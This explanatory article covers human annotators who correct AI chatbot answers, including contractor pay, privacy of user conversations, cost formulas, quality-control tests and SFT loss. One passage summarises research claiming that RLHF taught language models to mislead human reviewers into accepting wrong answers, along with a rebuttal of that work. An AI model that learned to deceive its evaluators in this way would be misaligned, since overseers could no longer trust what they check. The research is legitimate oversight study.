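In early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. It then paused hiring specialists, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that less than a week later the team had a new head, an engineer from the satellite-internet service Starlink, and still included hundreds of experts.

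So an in-house team isn't necessarily stable. xAI promised to pay the tutors it dismissed until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but it cut off their access to its systems immediately. It lost whatever they had learned about Grok's typical mistakes but hadn't written down. A company that hires in-house annotators for their knowledge of the product loses much of that benefit if it replaces a third of them overnight.

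The move to specialists makes sense if generalists had stopped finding mistakes that Grok couldn't avoid by itself, but xAI hasn't shown that this was the reason. It is also unclear how many of the tutors rewrote answers. xAI described the specialists' work as providing "inputs, labels and annotations", which could include corrections but also covers audio recordings and video sessions.

### Contractors by the thousand

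xAI was unusual in hiring its own annotators, since its rivals rely mainly on contractors from outside firms. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand of them, according to an internal document described by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. If each worked ten hours a week, a project of that size would use 100,000 hours every week. The imaginary Google exercise above, with 10,000 employees, produced 30,000 hours once.

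The best-documented of these projects is Project Lily, a smaller one in which hundreds of contractors read prompts that people have typed into ChatGPT. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal guides, chat channels and the contractors' dashboard to describe the work. A contractor picks a task, reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarizes what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

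The contractors only judge and comment on the answers; they don't rewrite them. OpenAI could have a model revise each answer to follow the critique, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with marked passages, or it could train a reward model on the ratings. Cox doesn't report which OpenAI does.

The summary would be worth copying in a correction project. An annotator who misreads the parent's question as a request for famous telescope pictures will write a good answer to the wrong question. With a one-line summary, reviewers can spot the misunderstanding before they check the facts.

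OpenAI's guide describes an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, is accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The line between warmth and flattery is a matter of company taste. An employee can learn it from colleagues or ask whoever wrote the guide, but thousands of contractors have to learn it almost entirely from the guide, and each interprets a vague sentence slightly differently.

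Most contractors come through vendors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to improve AI models. By April 2026, Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). One of these experts, Melania Poonacha, a pediatric hospitalist in San Francisco, worked ten hours a week.

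Part-time work has an advantage for quality because annotators can keep practicing their profession. A doctor who annotates for ten hours a week can still treat patients and so will hear when a guideline changes, while a doctor whom an AI company employs full time to correct answers will slowly get out of date.

### What contractors don't know

Workers hired through a vendor can be left unaware of what they are working on. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes a writer who goes by the name Katya and who turned to the vendor Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. She joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask, wrote ideal answers, and then listed in detail what made an answer ideal. These were demonstrations rather than corrections, and each took hours. Nobody told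 Katya what the project was for or whose model she was training, and managers called the company "the client".

This secrecy protects the client, since an annotator who works through Mercor this month may work for the client's competitor through another vendor the next. It also makes corrections harder to write. An annotator who knew that the telescope answer was for a search product would keep it short and cite its sources. If it were for a homework tutor, the same annotator might end with a question for the child. Without knowing the product, the annotator has to guess, and a reviewer who is also guessing may reject the correction.

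Employees also leak. CNBC could report on Google's request only because it saw an internal email to employees. That email, about a badge, was less sensitive than the Project Lily material that reached 404 Media, the outlet Cox writes for, because the Project Lily material included real users' prompts.

### Reading other people's conversations

Project Lily's dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary", which can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. Some of the prompts Cox saw contained sensitive information, and some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the matter secret. A person who works with the prompts told him that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

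OpenAI replied that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal details. It acknowledged that some details still get through. On its page about Privacy Filter, the company warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers or remove too much.

Both kinds of error matter to a correction project. If the filter misses a name, a stranger reads it. If the filter removed the child's age from the telescope prompt, even a careful annotator would not know to write for a nine-year-old and would write an answer for adults.

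Human review also raises the question of users' consent. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), it does so for users who have switched on a setting, after removing account identifiers. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article was published.

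Constantin argues that hiding usernames from contractors doesn't necessarily fulfill OpenAI's duties in Europe. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *EDPS v SRB* that an organization must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. The case was not about chatbots, so applying it to Project Lily is Constantin's own interpretation, though it seems reasonable.

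A developer can avoid much of this by having annotators write the prompts themselves, as Google's employees did when they tried out Bard, but people who invent questions for an AI company ask tidier ones than real users do. Opt-in conversations are more realistic, though the people who opt in may not be typical. If real conversations are necessary, there is a good case for having a small in-house team handle the sensitive ones, even if each correction costs more.

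### Where crowdworkers still fit

As the FITS results suggested, crowdworkers' rewrites probably help less as models improve. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Payment by the task also discourages workers from checking facts when they correct answers. If a platform pays $3 for correcting the telescope answer, a worker who simplifies the wording in five minutes earns $36 an hour. One who checks each claim, finds the 2004 photograph and reads NASA's announcement may take twenty minutes, and so earn $9 an hour. A developer that must pay by the task should make fact-checking a separate task with its own price.

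In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Posada, a Yale professor who studied Venezuelans doing this kind of work during their country's economic collapse. Posada thinks crowdwork's terms are spreading to higher-status jobs, and the book they discussed argues that gig-style conditions now reach even doctors and lawyers. Katya's experience fits that description, although she was a contractor with a background check and an hourly rate.

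Crowdworkers remain useful for questions that ordinary people can answer better than specialists. A hundred parents, for example, are more reliable than an astronomer at judging whether a corrected answer would hold a nine-year-old's attention.

### Pay and working conditions

Contractor rates vary widely. PYMNTS, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives figures for several professions, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) adds an average for Mercor. The job board AITraining.jobs collects advertised rates from many platforms. It summarizes them on its front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, and compares them for US residents in *The AI Training Rate Card*. The board earns referral fees, so it has an interest in making the work look attractive.

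| Work | Pay per hour | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | October 2026, PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance at the best-paying platform (Surge AI) | $300 (median advertised) | December 2026, AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed-matter physicist | Up to $170 | October 2026, PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | October 2026, PYMNTS |
| Average at Mercor | $110 | October 2026, EconoTimes |
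| All kinds of AI training work, 49 platforms | $50 (median advertised) | December 2026, AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance at the worst-paying platform (Volga Partners) | $24 (median advertised) | December 2026, AITraining.jobs |

The $300 and $24 jobs are in the same broad field and open to people in the same country. Some of the gap must reflect different tasks, since a surgeon's review of a treatment plan and a bookkeeper's labeling of invoices could both count as "Law, Medicine & Finance". Even so, a developer can't infer an annotator's skill from the price a vendor charges.

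Nearly all of these are advertised rates, and workers can't know from an advertisement how many hours of work there will be. Katya's project at Mercor stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Mercor next offered her work on a Sunday evening, with an online briefing due to start 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep, because she had learned that a project could end suddenly.

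She had also liked the job. The tasks interested her, the pay was good, and it felt to her like real employment. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many workers in similar positions: professionals between jobs, underemployed writers, graduates with advanced degrees facing a bad job market, and full-time workers earning extra money in the evenings.

Not everyone finds the work interesting. A contractor dismissed for using AI told Cox, "I felt no joy in the work". Another, who has trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. It would be harder to hide this in a correction, where a reviewer can read the text, than in a choice between two answers, where deliberately picking the worse one looks just like an honest opinion.

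*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is openly critical of the industry. It covers low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure, but also the flexibility that workers value. Unpaid time can lower the real wage considerably. Someone who works 20 hours at $50 an hour and spends another five unpaid hours on training and waiting earns $40 an hour.

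Conditions have been much worse for the lowest-paid workers. In January 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that an outsourcing firm's workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. That work did not involve rewriting answers. In October 2025, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report in Dawn, still described data work as badly paid and exhausting.

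Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and enforces its ban on using language models for the tasks. When Reuters asked xAI about the layoffs, the company referred it to the post about hiring specialists. Neither reply covers sudden cancellations or unpaid hours, which also affect the quality of the data. An annotator who expects a project to end within days has little reason to study a long guide.

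### The cost of a usable correction

An hourly rate becomes meaningful once it is combined with the time each correction takes and the share of corrections that pass review:

$$C = \frac{w_a t_a + w_r t_r}{s}$$

*C* is the cost of one usable correction. The annotator's hourly wage is *w*ₐ and the time spent writing is *t*ₐ. The reviewer's wage and time are *w*ᵣ and *t*ᵣ, and *s* is the share of corrections that the reviewer accepts. Dividing by *s* spreads the cost of the rejected corrections over the accepted ones.

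If a contractor earns $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write a correction, the correction costs $10. A reviewer who earns $45 an hour and spends six minutes on it adds $4.50. If reviewers accept 70% of the corrections, each usable one costs $14.50 ÷ 0.7, or $20.71. An employee who earns $100 an hour might need only 15 minutes because they know the product and the topic. With three minutes of review by a colleague at the same wage, each correction costs $30. If 95% pass, each usable one costs $31.58.

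The employee earns more than three times as much per hour but costs only about one and a half times as much per usable correction. The contractor remains cheaper until the share of corrections accepted falls to about 46%, since $14.50 ÷ 0.46 is about $31.50.

All these numbers are illustrative, as are the times and acceptance rates below. The $50 and $400 wages come from the advertisements above.

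| Annotator and reviewer | Cost of one attempt | Share accepted | Cost per usable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor at $30, 20 minutes; reviewer at $45, 6 minutes | $14.50 | 70% | $20.71 |
| Employee at $100, 15 minutes; colleague at $100, 3 minutes | $30.00 | 95% | $31.58 |
| Hurried contractor at $30, 10 minutes; reviewer at $45, 6 minutes | $9.50 | 40% | $23.75 |
| Contractor at $50, 20 minutes; reviewer at $75, 6 minutes | $24.17 | 70% | $34.52 |
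| Attorney at $400, 20 minutes; second attorney at $400, 6 minutes | $173.33 | 90% | $192.59 |

The contractor's advantage depends heavily on the wage of $30, which is low for late 2026. At the median advertised rate of $50, with the reviewer's pay raised in proportion, the contractor costs more than the employee. The two cost the same when the contractor's wage is about $46. A vendor's fee would add to the contractor's cost, because the formula uses the price the developer pays and the advertised rates are what the worker receives. However, the median covers all kinds of AI training work, and a developer may well find good people for less.

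The employee's $100 wage is also too simple a measure of cost. If the employee is an engineer whose absence delays a product, the true cost of the hour is the cost of the delay. Google's use of its own employees therefore still had a cost.

Pushing people to work faster can raise the cost of each usable correction. The hurried contractor in the table takes half as long as the careful one, but each usable correction costs about $3 more because the reviewer still has to read all the unusable ones. This is a financial reason to avoid time pressure, in addition to any concern for the workers.

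A correction by an attorney costs nearly $200, about six times as much as the employee's, but an engineer at $100 can't do the job. Law is among the fields that Google told its staff to leave alone in 2023. Because attorneys' corrections are so expensive, it is worth finding out first which legal questions the model gets wrong.

The formula leaves out some costs, including the cost of training annotators. Suppose a new contractor spends five paid hours on the guide, which costs $150. If the project lasts ten weeks at 40 hours a week, the contractor will produce about 840 usable corrections, and the training adds 18 cents to each. If the client cancels after two eight-hour days, the contractor will have produced about 34, and the training adds about $4.50 to each. When the training is unpaid, the worker bears this cost.

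The formula also assumes that rejected corrections are discarded. If the reviewer can repair a rejected correction in eight more minutes, at a cost of $6, the contractor's usable corrections cost $16.30 each instead of $20.71, but nobody has checked the repaired ones.

A more serious weakness is that reviewers can accept wrong corrections, so lenient review makes every workforce look cheaper than it is. If one in ten of the contractor's accepted corrections still contains a smooth-sounding mistake, like "Caboano", the cost per right correction rises from $20.71 to $23.01, and the developer also trains the model on the wrong ones.

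### Testing employees against contractors

The comparison depends heavily on the acceptance rates of 95% and 70%, which are invented. The experiments by Kreutzer, Xu, CH-Wang, Wu and their colleagues don't provide real rates to replace them, because none compared a company's own staff with contractors on the same corrections. The reporting on Google, xAI and OpenAI doesn't include acceptance rates for either group.

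Figures from a project like Google's would be misleading anyway. Its employees chose topics they understood, while contractors often have to take whatever the project needs. The employees would therefore have had a high acceptance rate even if they were no better than contractors at correcting a typical answer. A fair test has to give both groups the same answers to correct.

Such a test is affordable, at $8,900 using the illustrative costs above. For each of 200 bad answers, an employee and a contractor would both write a correction without seeing the other's, and their times would be recorded. If reviewers accepted 90% of the employees' corrections and 80% of the contractors', the difference would be ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17. This would show a real difference but not measure it precisely. A gap as wide as 95% against 70% would be obvious with far fewer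 answers.

Choosing reviewers is the hard part. Employees may mistake the company's usual style for quality, even when they don't know who wrote what. It would be better to have an outside specialist check the facts and someone who knows the product judge the tone.

Employees are the obvious people to write the instructions and the first hundred or so example corrections, because they can quickly find out what the researchers want. Contractors can then supply the volume and the specialist knowledge. For the telescope answer, an astronomer on contract would catch the false claim about the first picture, an employee would decide whether a planet discovered in 2017 counts as a new discovery, and a parent on a crowdwork platform could read the result to a nine-year-old.

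## Collecting corrections and checking them

A pass rate means little unless the reviewers can tell a good correction from a bad one, because a reviewer who accepts everything gives every group of annotators a pass rate of 100%. The chip maker NVIDIA had a version of this problem when it collected thousands of corrected answers, and its researchers published the procedure and its faults. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries to comment on chatbots' answers and edit them. NVIDIA wanted the data for training models that criticize and edit other models' answers, but most of the steps would suit any correction project.

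### From a real prompt to a corrected answer

The prompts came from two collections of real ChatGPT conversations: ShareGPT, which users contributed voluntarily, and the much larger WildChat. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe requests and told annotators to skip any prompt that contained personal details such as a name or phone number. They also removed general and science prompts shorter than ten characters, which were mostly "Hi" and "Hello". They then sampled evenly across about 4,400 topics, with extra weight on complex prompts. Without even sampling, annotators would probably have spent much of their time on a few popular subjects.

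The researchers discarded ChatGPT's answers and generated two new ones for each prompt, using models with 2 billion to several hundred billion weights. A developer correcting its own chatbot would generate the answers with that chatbot instead, so that people correct the mistakes it makes.

Three to five annotators then commented on each answer in two to ten sentences. Every comment had to open with a set verdict, from "The response is not helpful" through "slightly", "partially" and "mostly" to "perfectly helpful". This makes verdicts easy to compare, and an editor can learn what to change from the free text that follows. Annotators saw both answers to a prompt before settling on their comments, which kept them from being too harsh about small faults. Those who worked on science or programming needed a relevant degree or professional experience. NVIDIA encouraged everyone to check facts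 online but banned them from using language models.

Wang and colleagues kept only the three comments with the closest verdicts for editing, because the outliers in early samples tended to be wrong. If four people find an answer perfectly helpful and a fifth finds it only slightly helpful, the fifth has usually misread something.

This rule would fail on the telescope answer. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of noticing that Webb didn't take the first picture of an exoplanet. With five annotators, the chance that at least one notices is 67%, but the chance that three or more do is only 6%. When only one or two notice, the three who agree most all missed the mistake. So in about nine out of ten cases where someone notices the mistake, the rule discards the correct comment. A developer can avoid this by having someone check every comment that disputes a fact, however many other annotators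 were satisfied.

Wang and colleagues dropped answers that most annotators judged perfect, because an editor couldn't improve them, and answers that most judged not helpful at all, because an editor would have to write new ones. Separate groups of annotators edited the rest according to the comments and summarized their changes.

NVIDIA didn't ask the editors which comments they had used, so Wang and colleagues later had a language model compare each comment with the editor's summary. They removed comments that the summary didn't address, which left an average of 2.3 comments per edit. But an editor can write "fixed the date" without fixing it. It would be safer to compare the old and new texts, and to have editors mark which comment prompted each change while editing.

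The final data contains comments on 81,642 answers but edited versions of only 14,461, or 18%. At that rate, a developer who copied this procedure would need people to read more than 50,000 answers to get 10,000 corrections. The data also contains no very long answers, because NVIDIA skipped prompts that called for more than 2,000 words. Its contracts with the vendors didn't cover the extra effort.

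### Editors who ignored the comments

Early in the project, many editors made the changes they thought were needed instead of following the comments. NVIDIA had these tasks redone, so 3,274 general and science answers ended up with both a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened them by 32.

The editors had ignored the comments because they disagreed with them. When the researchers read a sample of these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incentives. An editor who agrees that an answer needs restructuring then has to restructure it, while a commenter can point out a large fault without having to fix it. Deleting a weak passage is also quicker than writing a better one.

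Incentives may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups came from different places. Of those who commented on general answers, 57% were in the United States and 3% in Mexico, compared with 40% and 44% of the editors. Separately recruited groups could easily have different ideas of what makes an answer helpful, even if both work carefully. It would help to have each group try the other's task on a few dozen answers before the project starts.

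Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the prompt "Tourism marriage" with eight numbered points about destination weddings. One commenter objected that the point about unique experiences was generic. The good edit only deletes that point. The bad edit also drops a point about the local economy and adds a warning about vendors' prices and a paragraph about couples who marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

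That paragraph is useful, and some readers would prefer the bad edit. But it doesn't suit NVIDIA's purpose, because a model trained on it would learn to make changes nobody requested. A developer who only wanted a good answer to train on might reasonably keep the edit, so the instructions should tell editors whether they may go beyond the comments.

In this example the bad edit makes the answer longer and the good edit makes it shorter, the reverse of the average pattern. The change in length is almost useless for judging a single correction because it varies so much between edits, with a standard deviation of 700 to 800 characters. But if one editor's average over a few hundred corrections is far below everyone else's, someone should read a sample of that editor's work. The comparison has to stay within one kind of task, because editors of programming answers added 782 characters on average,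 probably explanations and code for unusual cases.

### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can paste the telescope answer into a chatbot and get a fluent rewrite in seconds. The developer then pays the annotator for text it could have generated itself.

In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated how common this was. The researchers paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract, and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, giving an estimate of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%. Records of the workers' keystrokes support the classifier to some extent, since it classed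 all five summaries typed without any pasting as human-written.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, larger experiment on another platform, Prolific, which assigned 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles. The researchers estimated that 28% of workers used a language model when there were no restrictions. Directly asking workers not to use one, and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, reduced this to 16%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made no clear difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one didn't help much either, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest checks, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

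These percentages are now out of date, since chatbots have become much better and far more common. The summaries classed as machine-written kept 40% of the keywords carrying essential information, compared with 31% for those classed as human, but they were also much more alike. If AI produces better text, a ban on using it needs to be justified.

The reason to have a person write corrections is that they should add something the model lacks. A good summary needs only what is in the abstract, but the telescope answer needed an outside fact. If a chatbot can supply that fact reliably, the developer doesn't need the annotator for that answer either. It makes sense to let a model attempt every correction first and have people correct the answers where it fails.

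OpenAI's contractors are still using AI in 2026, and some have lost their jobs for it. One told Cox that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed immediately. Under internal rules, reviewers should look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers must not use AI themselves, even to check grammar or translate their comments. They also must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

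The rules ban GPTZero and all other detection software as unreliable. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West found in 2023 that GPTZero recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Today's detectors may do better, but false accusations would still be a problem. If contractors used a chatbot for 100 of 1,000 pieces of work, a detector that caught 60% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 60 pieces correctly and 45 wrongly. That means 43% of the accusations would be false, which is far too many when the penalty is dismissal.

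AI-text detectors are even less suitable for corrections, because a language model wrote most of the text. A detector would correctly classify the corrected telescope answer as AI text even if the annotator had spent 20 minutes finding the 2004 photograph. Only the changed words are relevant, and a single word such as "its" is too little text to show whether a person typed it.

Human reviewers may not be much more accurate than the software. A contractor told Cox that when reviewers post an example in a chat channel and ask whether AI wrote it, their colleagues usually say yes. Either the reviewers' suspicions are usually right or their colleagues are quick to agree. OpenAI could find out which by testing reviewers on texts of known origin. Until it does, keeping the reasons for an accusation secret is hard to defend, because a contractor wrongly accused for using dashes has no way to respond.

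A record of how the annotator made the correction is better evidence. The developer can allow pasting but log it, so that a single paste replacing the whole answer stands out. Blocking paste would remove this clue, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. The developer can also ask for the source of each new fact and the reason for the change, which an annotator who really found the 2004 photograph can give in a sentence.

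### Careless and deliberately bad work

The contractor who admitted to choosing answers at random, or picking the worst on purpose, doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. That is a fair point for comparisons, where one person's bad labels have little effect among many good ones, unless a large share of the workforce behaves the same way.

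Hidden test pairs in which one answer is clearly better can catch such people. Suppose each annotator gets 20 test pairs and must get at least 15 right to pass. A careful annotator who is right 90% of the time will pass 99% of the time, while someone who chooses at random will pass only 2% of the time. Someone who tries to pick the worse answer every time, and succeeds 90% of the time, will get about two right and is the easiest to catch. The test works only if the pairs look like ordinary ones, because a saboteur who recognizes them can answer only those honestly.

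In most projects only one person corrects each answer, so other annotators can't outvote a bad correction, and the model trains on it directly. An annotator who wanted to do harm could improve the style of the telescope answer while changing the year of the first picture from 2004 to 2014. A reviewer who reads only for style would accept it. Requiring a source for every changed fact makes this riskier for the annotator, as long as reviewers open some of the sources.

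### Mistakes that careful people miss

Skilled people miss mistakes even when they have plenty of time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. Some of them planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Others reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per example, and could run it and look things up. Language models found substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers.

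McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors making fewer remarks per review than the models. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers add that better human reviewers surely exist, but these contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

One of the models was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer without a critique, the new rating was substantially lower in only 6% of cases.

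The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. CriticGPT also invented faults more often than people did, and some reviewers may have believed them. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a second human opinion alone, because the second person tends to miss the same things as the first.

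Training could make the problem worse by teaching models to write mistakes that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long texts and with programming problems. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for that task, and from 47% to 70% with a general reward model. On the programming problems, it rose from 30% to 48%.

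These increases are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code for Wen's experiments. The bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. The researchers fixed and repeated one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't repeat the others, so RLHF may still have this effect.

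Even before RLHF, people accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions, so this error rate doesn't depend on the disputed training. They made these errors even though Wen and colleagues paid twice as much for a right verdict as for a wrong one. The main reason is probably the three-minute time limit, since the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Reviewers who get six minutes to check a long correction have much the same problem.

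An AI critic can help annotators review answers. In McAleese's experiments, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented faults than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its remarks but less often added their own. Annotators should therefore finish their own correction before they see the critique, so that they don't merely check the model's list. Developers can still ban private chatbots, because they supply the critic themselves and know which suggestions came from it.

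A developer can estimate how many mistakes remain after correction by adapting OpenAI's method of planting bugs. The OpenAI contractors edited a good answer to make it subtly wrong, described the bug, and checked that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. In a correction project, someone could plant one false statement in each of 20 correct answers and mix those answers with the ordinary tasks. If annotators repair 12 of the 20, they catch about 60% of such mistakes. If they also repair 90 real mistakes in the same batch, it probably started with about 150, and about 60 remain.

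That estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder to detect, but they could only compare them with natural bugs that a person had already caught. Nobody knows how planted bugs compare with the natural ones that everyone missed. The planted mistakes must also be removed before training, which is easy to forget.

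### Disagreement without a mistake

Wang and colleagues treated a very large gap between two verdicts as a sign that someone had overlooked or misunderstood something. That is often true, but two annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake. One might cut the telescope answer to two points to keep a nine-year-old's attention, while another might keep all three and explain what a galaxy is.

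People even disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by the most likely cause.

| Likely cause | Share of cases | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
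| The person has no opinion but must give a score | 57% | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave such items out |
| The person forms an opinion on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | State in the guide which consideration matters most |
| The person misreads or rushes the task | 9% | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Improve the task or screen the annotators |
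| The person has a real view that isn't settled yet | 2% (one case) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Keep the scores |

Ghafouri and colleagues inferred these causes from the content and the scores, so the percentages are rough. The greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is still a good example, because nobody has a strong opinion about it. NVIDIA avoided some useless data of this kind by removing very short prompts.

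The wording of a prompt can also change how people rate it. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average.

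Consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. A person who gives nearly every prompt 100 is very consistent without reading carefully, and this could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better models. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency when hiring and has to repeat some items to detect it.

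Annotators may understand the instructions differently, and repeating items doesn't reveal this. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can give consistent answers on repeated items while the two disagree about every answer to a worried parent. To discover this, someone has to ask them how they interpret the word or read the reasons they give for their corrections.

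Developers can also use the reasons to decide how to handle a disagreement. If two people disagree about whether Webb took the first picture of an exoplanet, a third can look it up. If they disagree about whether two points are better than three, the developer can set a rule or accept both versions. In both cases, it would be wrong to average the two or drop the person in the minority.

### A checklist of tests

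A project can run most of these tests on a sample of 5–10% of the work instead of on every correction, and keeping the logs takes almost no extra work once the editing software records them.

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the old and new texts with the comments | Ignored comments and changes that nobody requested | Faults that no comment mentions |
| Ask for a source for each changed fact, and have a reviewer open it | Invented facts and deliberate falsehoods | False statements that the annotator left unchanged |
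| Plant false statements in some answers | Annotators who polish the style but miss mistakes | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Include comparisons with a known right answer | Random choices and deliberate choice of the worst answer | Saboteurs who recognize the test items |
| Log typing and pasting, and ask for the reason for a change | Whole answers pasted from a chatbot | Chatbot text that the annotator retypes |
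| Compare each annotator's average time and change in length with others on the same kind of task | Hurried work and a habit of deleting | Any single bad correction |
| Show an AI critique after the annotator has finished | Mistakes that people tend to overlook | Mistakes that the AI also overlooks; it may add invented ones |
| Repeat a few items some weeks later | Scores with no settled opinion behind them | A consistent misreading of the instructions |
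| Ask annotators what the main terms in the guide mean to them | Different readings of words such as "helpful" | Carelessness |
| Have an outside specialist check 100 random accepted corrections | Lenient reviewers | Rare mistakes: even if all 100 are right, up to about 3% of the rest could be wrong |

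## Training on the corrected answer itself

Once a correction passes review, a developer can use it as a target answer for SFT. What the model learns from it depends largely on which words the annotator changed and on whether the model had the information needed to produce the new wording.

### Which tokens supply the loss

Written out token by token, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

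The only new symbol is the mask *m*, which is 1 for every token of the answer and 0 for every token of the prompt, so the model learns to answer questions and not to write them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained its chat models this way. During SFT, the model processes the whole corrected answer at once, without generating any text, and computes the probability of each token given the corrected text before it.

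Suppose an annotator changes eight tokens of a 100-token answer. The model picked the other 92 itself, so it probably finds them likely. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the loss divides like this:

| Tokens | Number | Probability of each | Loss of each | Total loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 92 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 9.7 | 29% |
| Changed | 8 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 24.0 | 71% |

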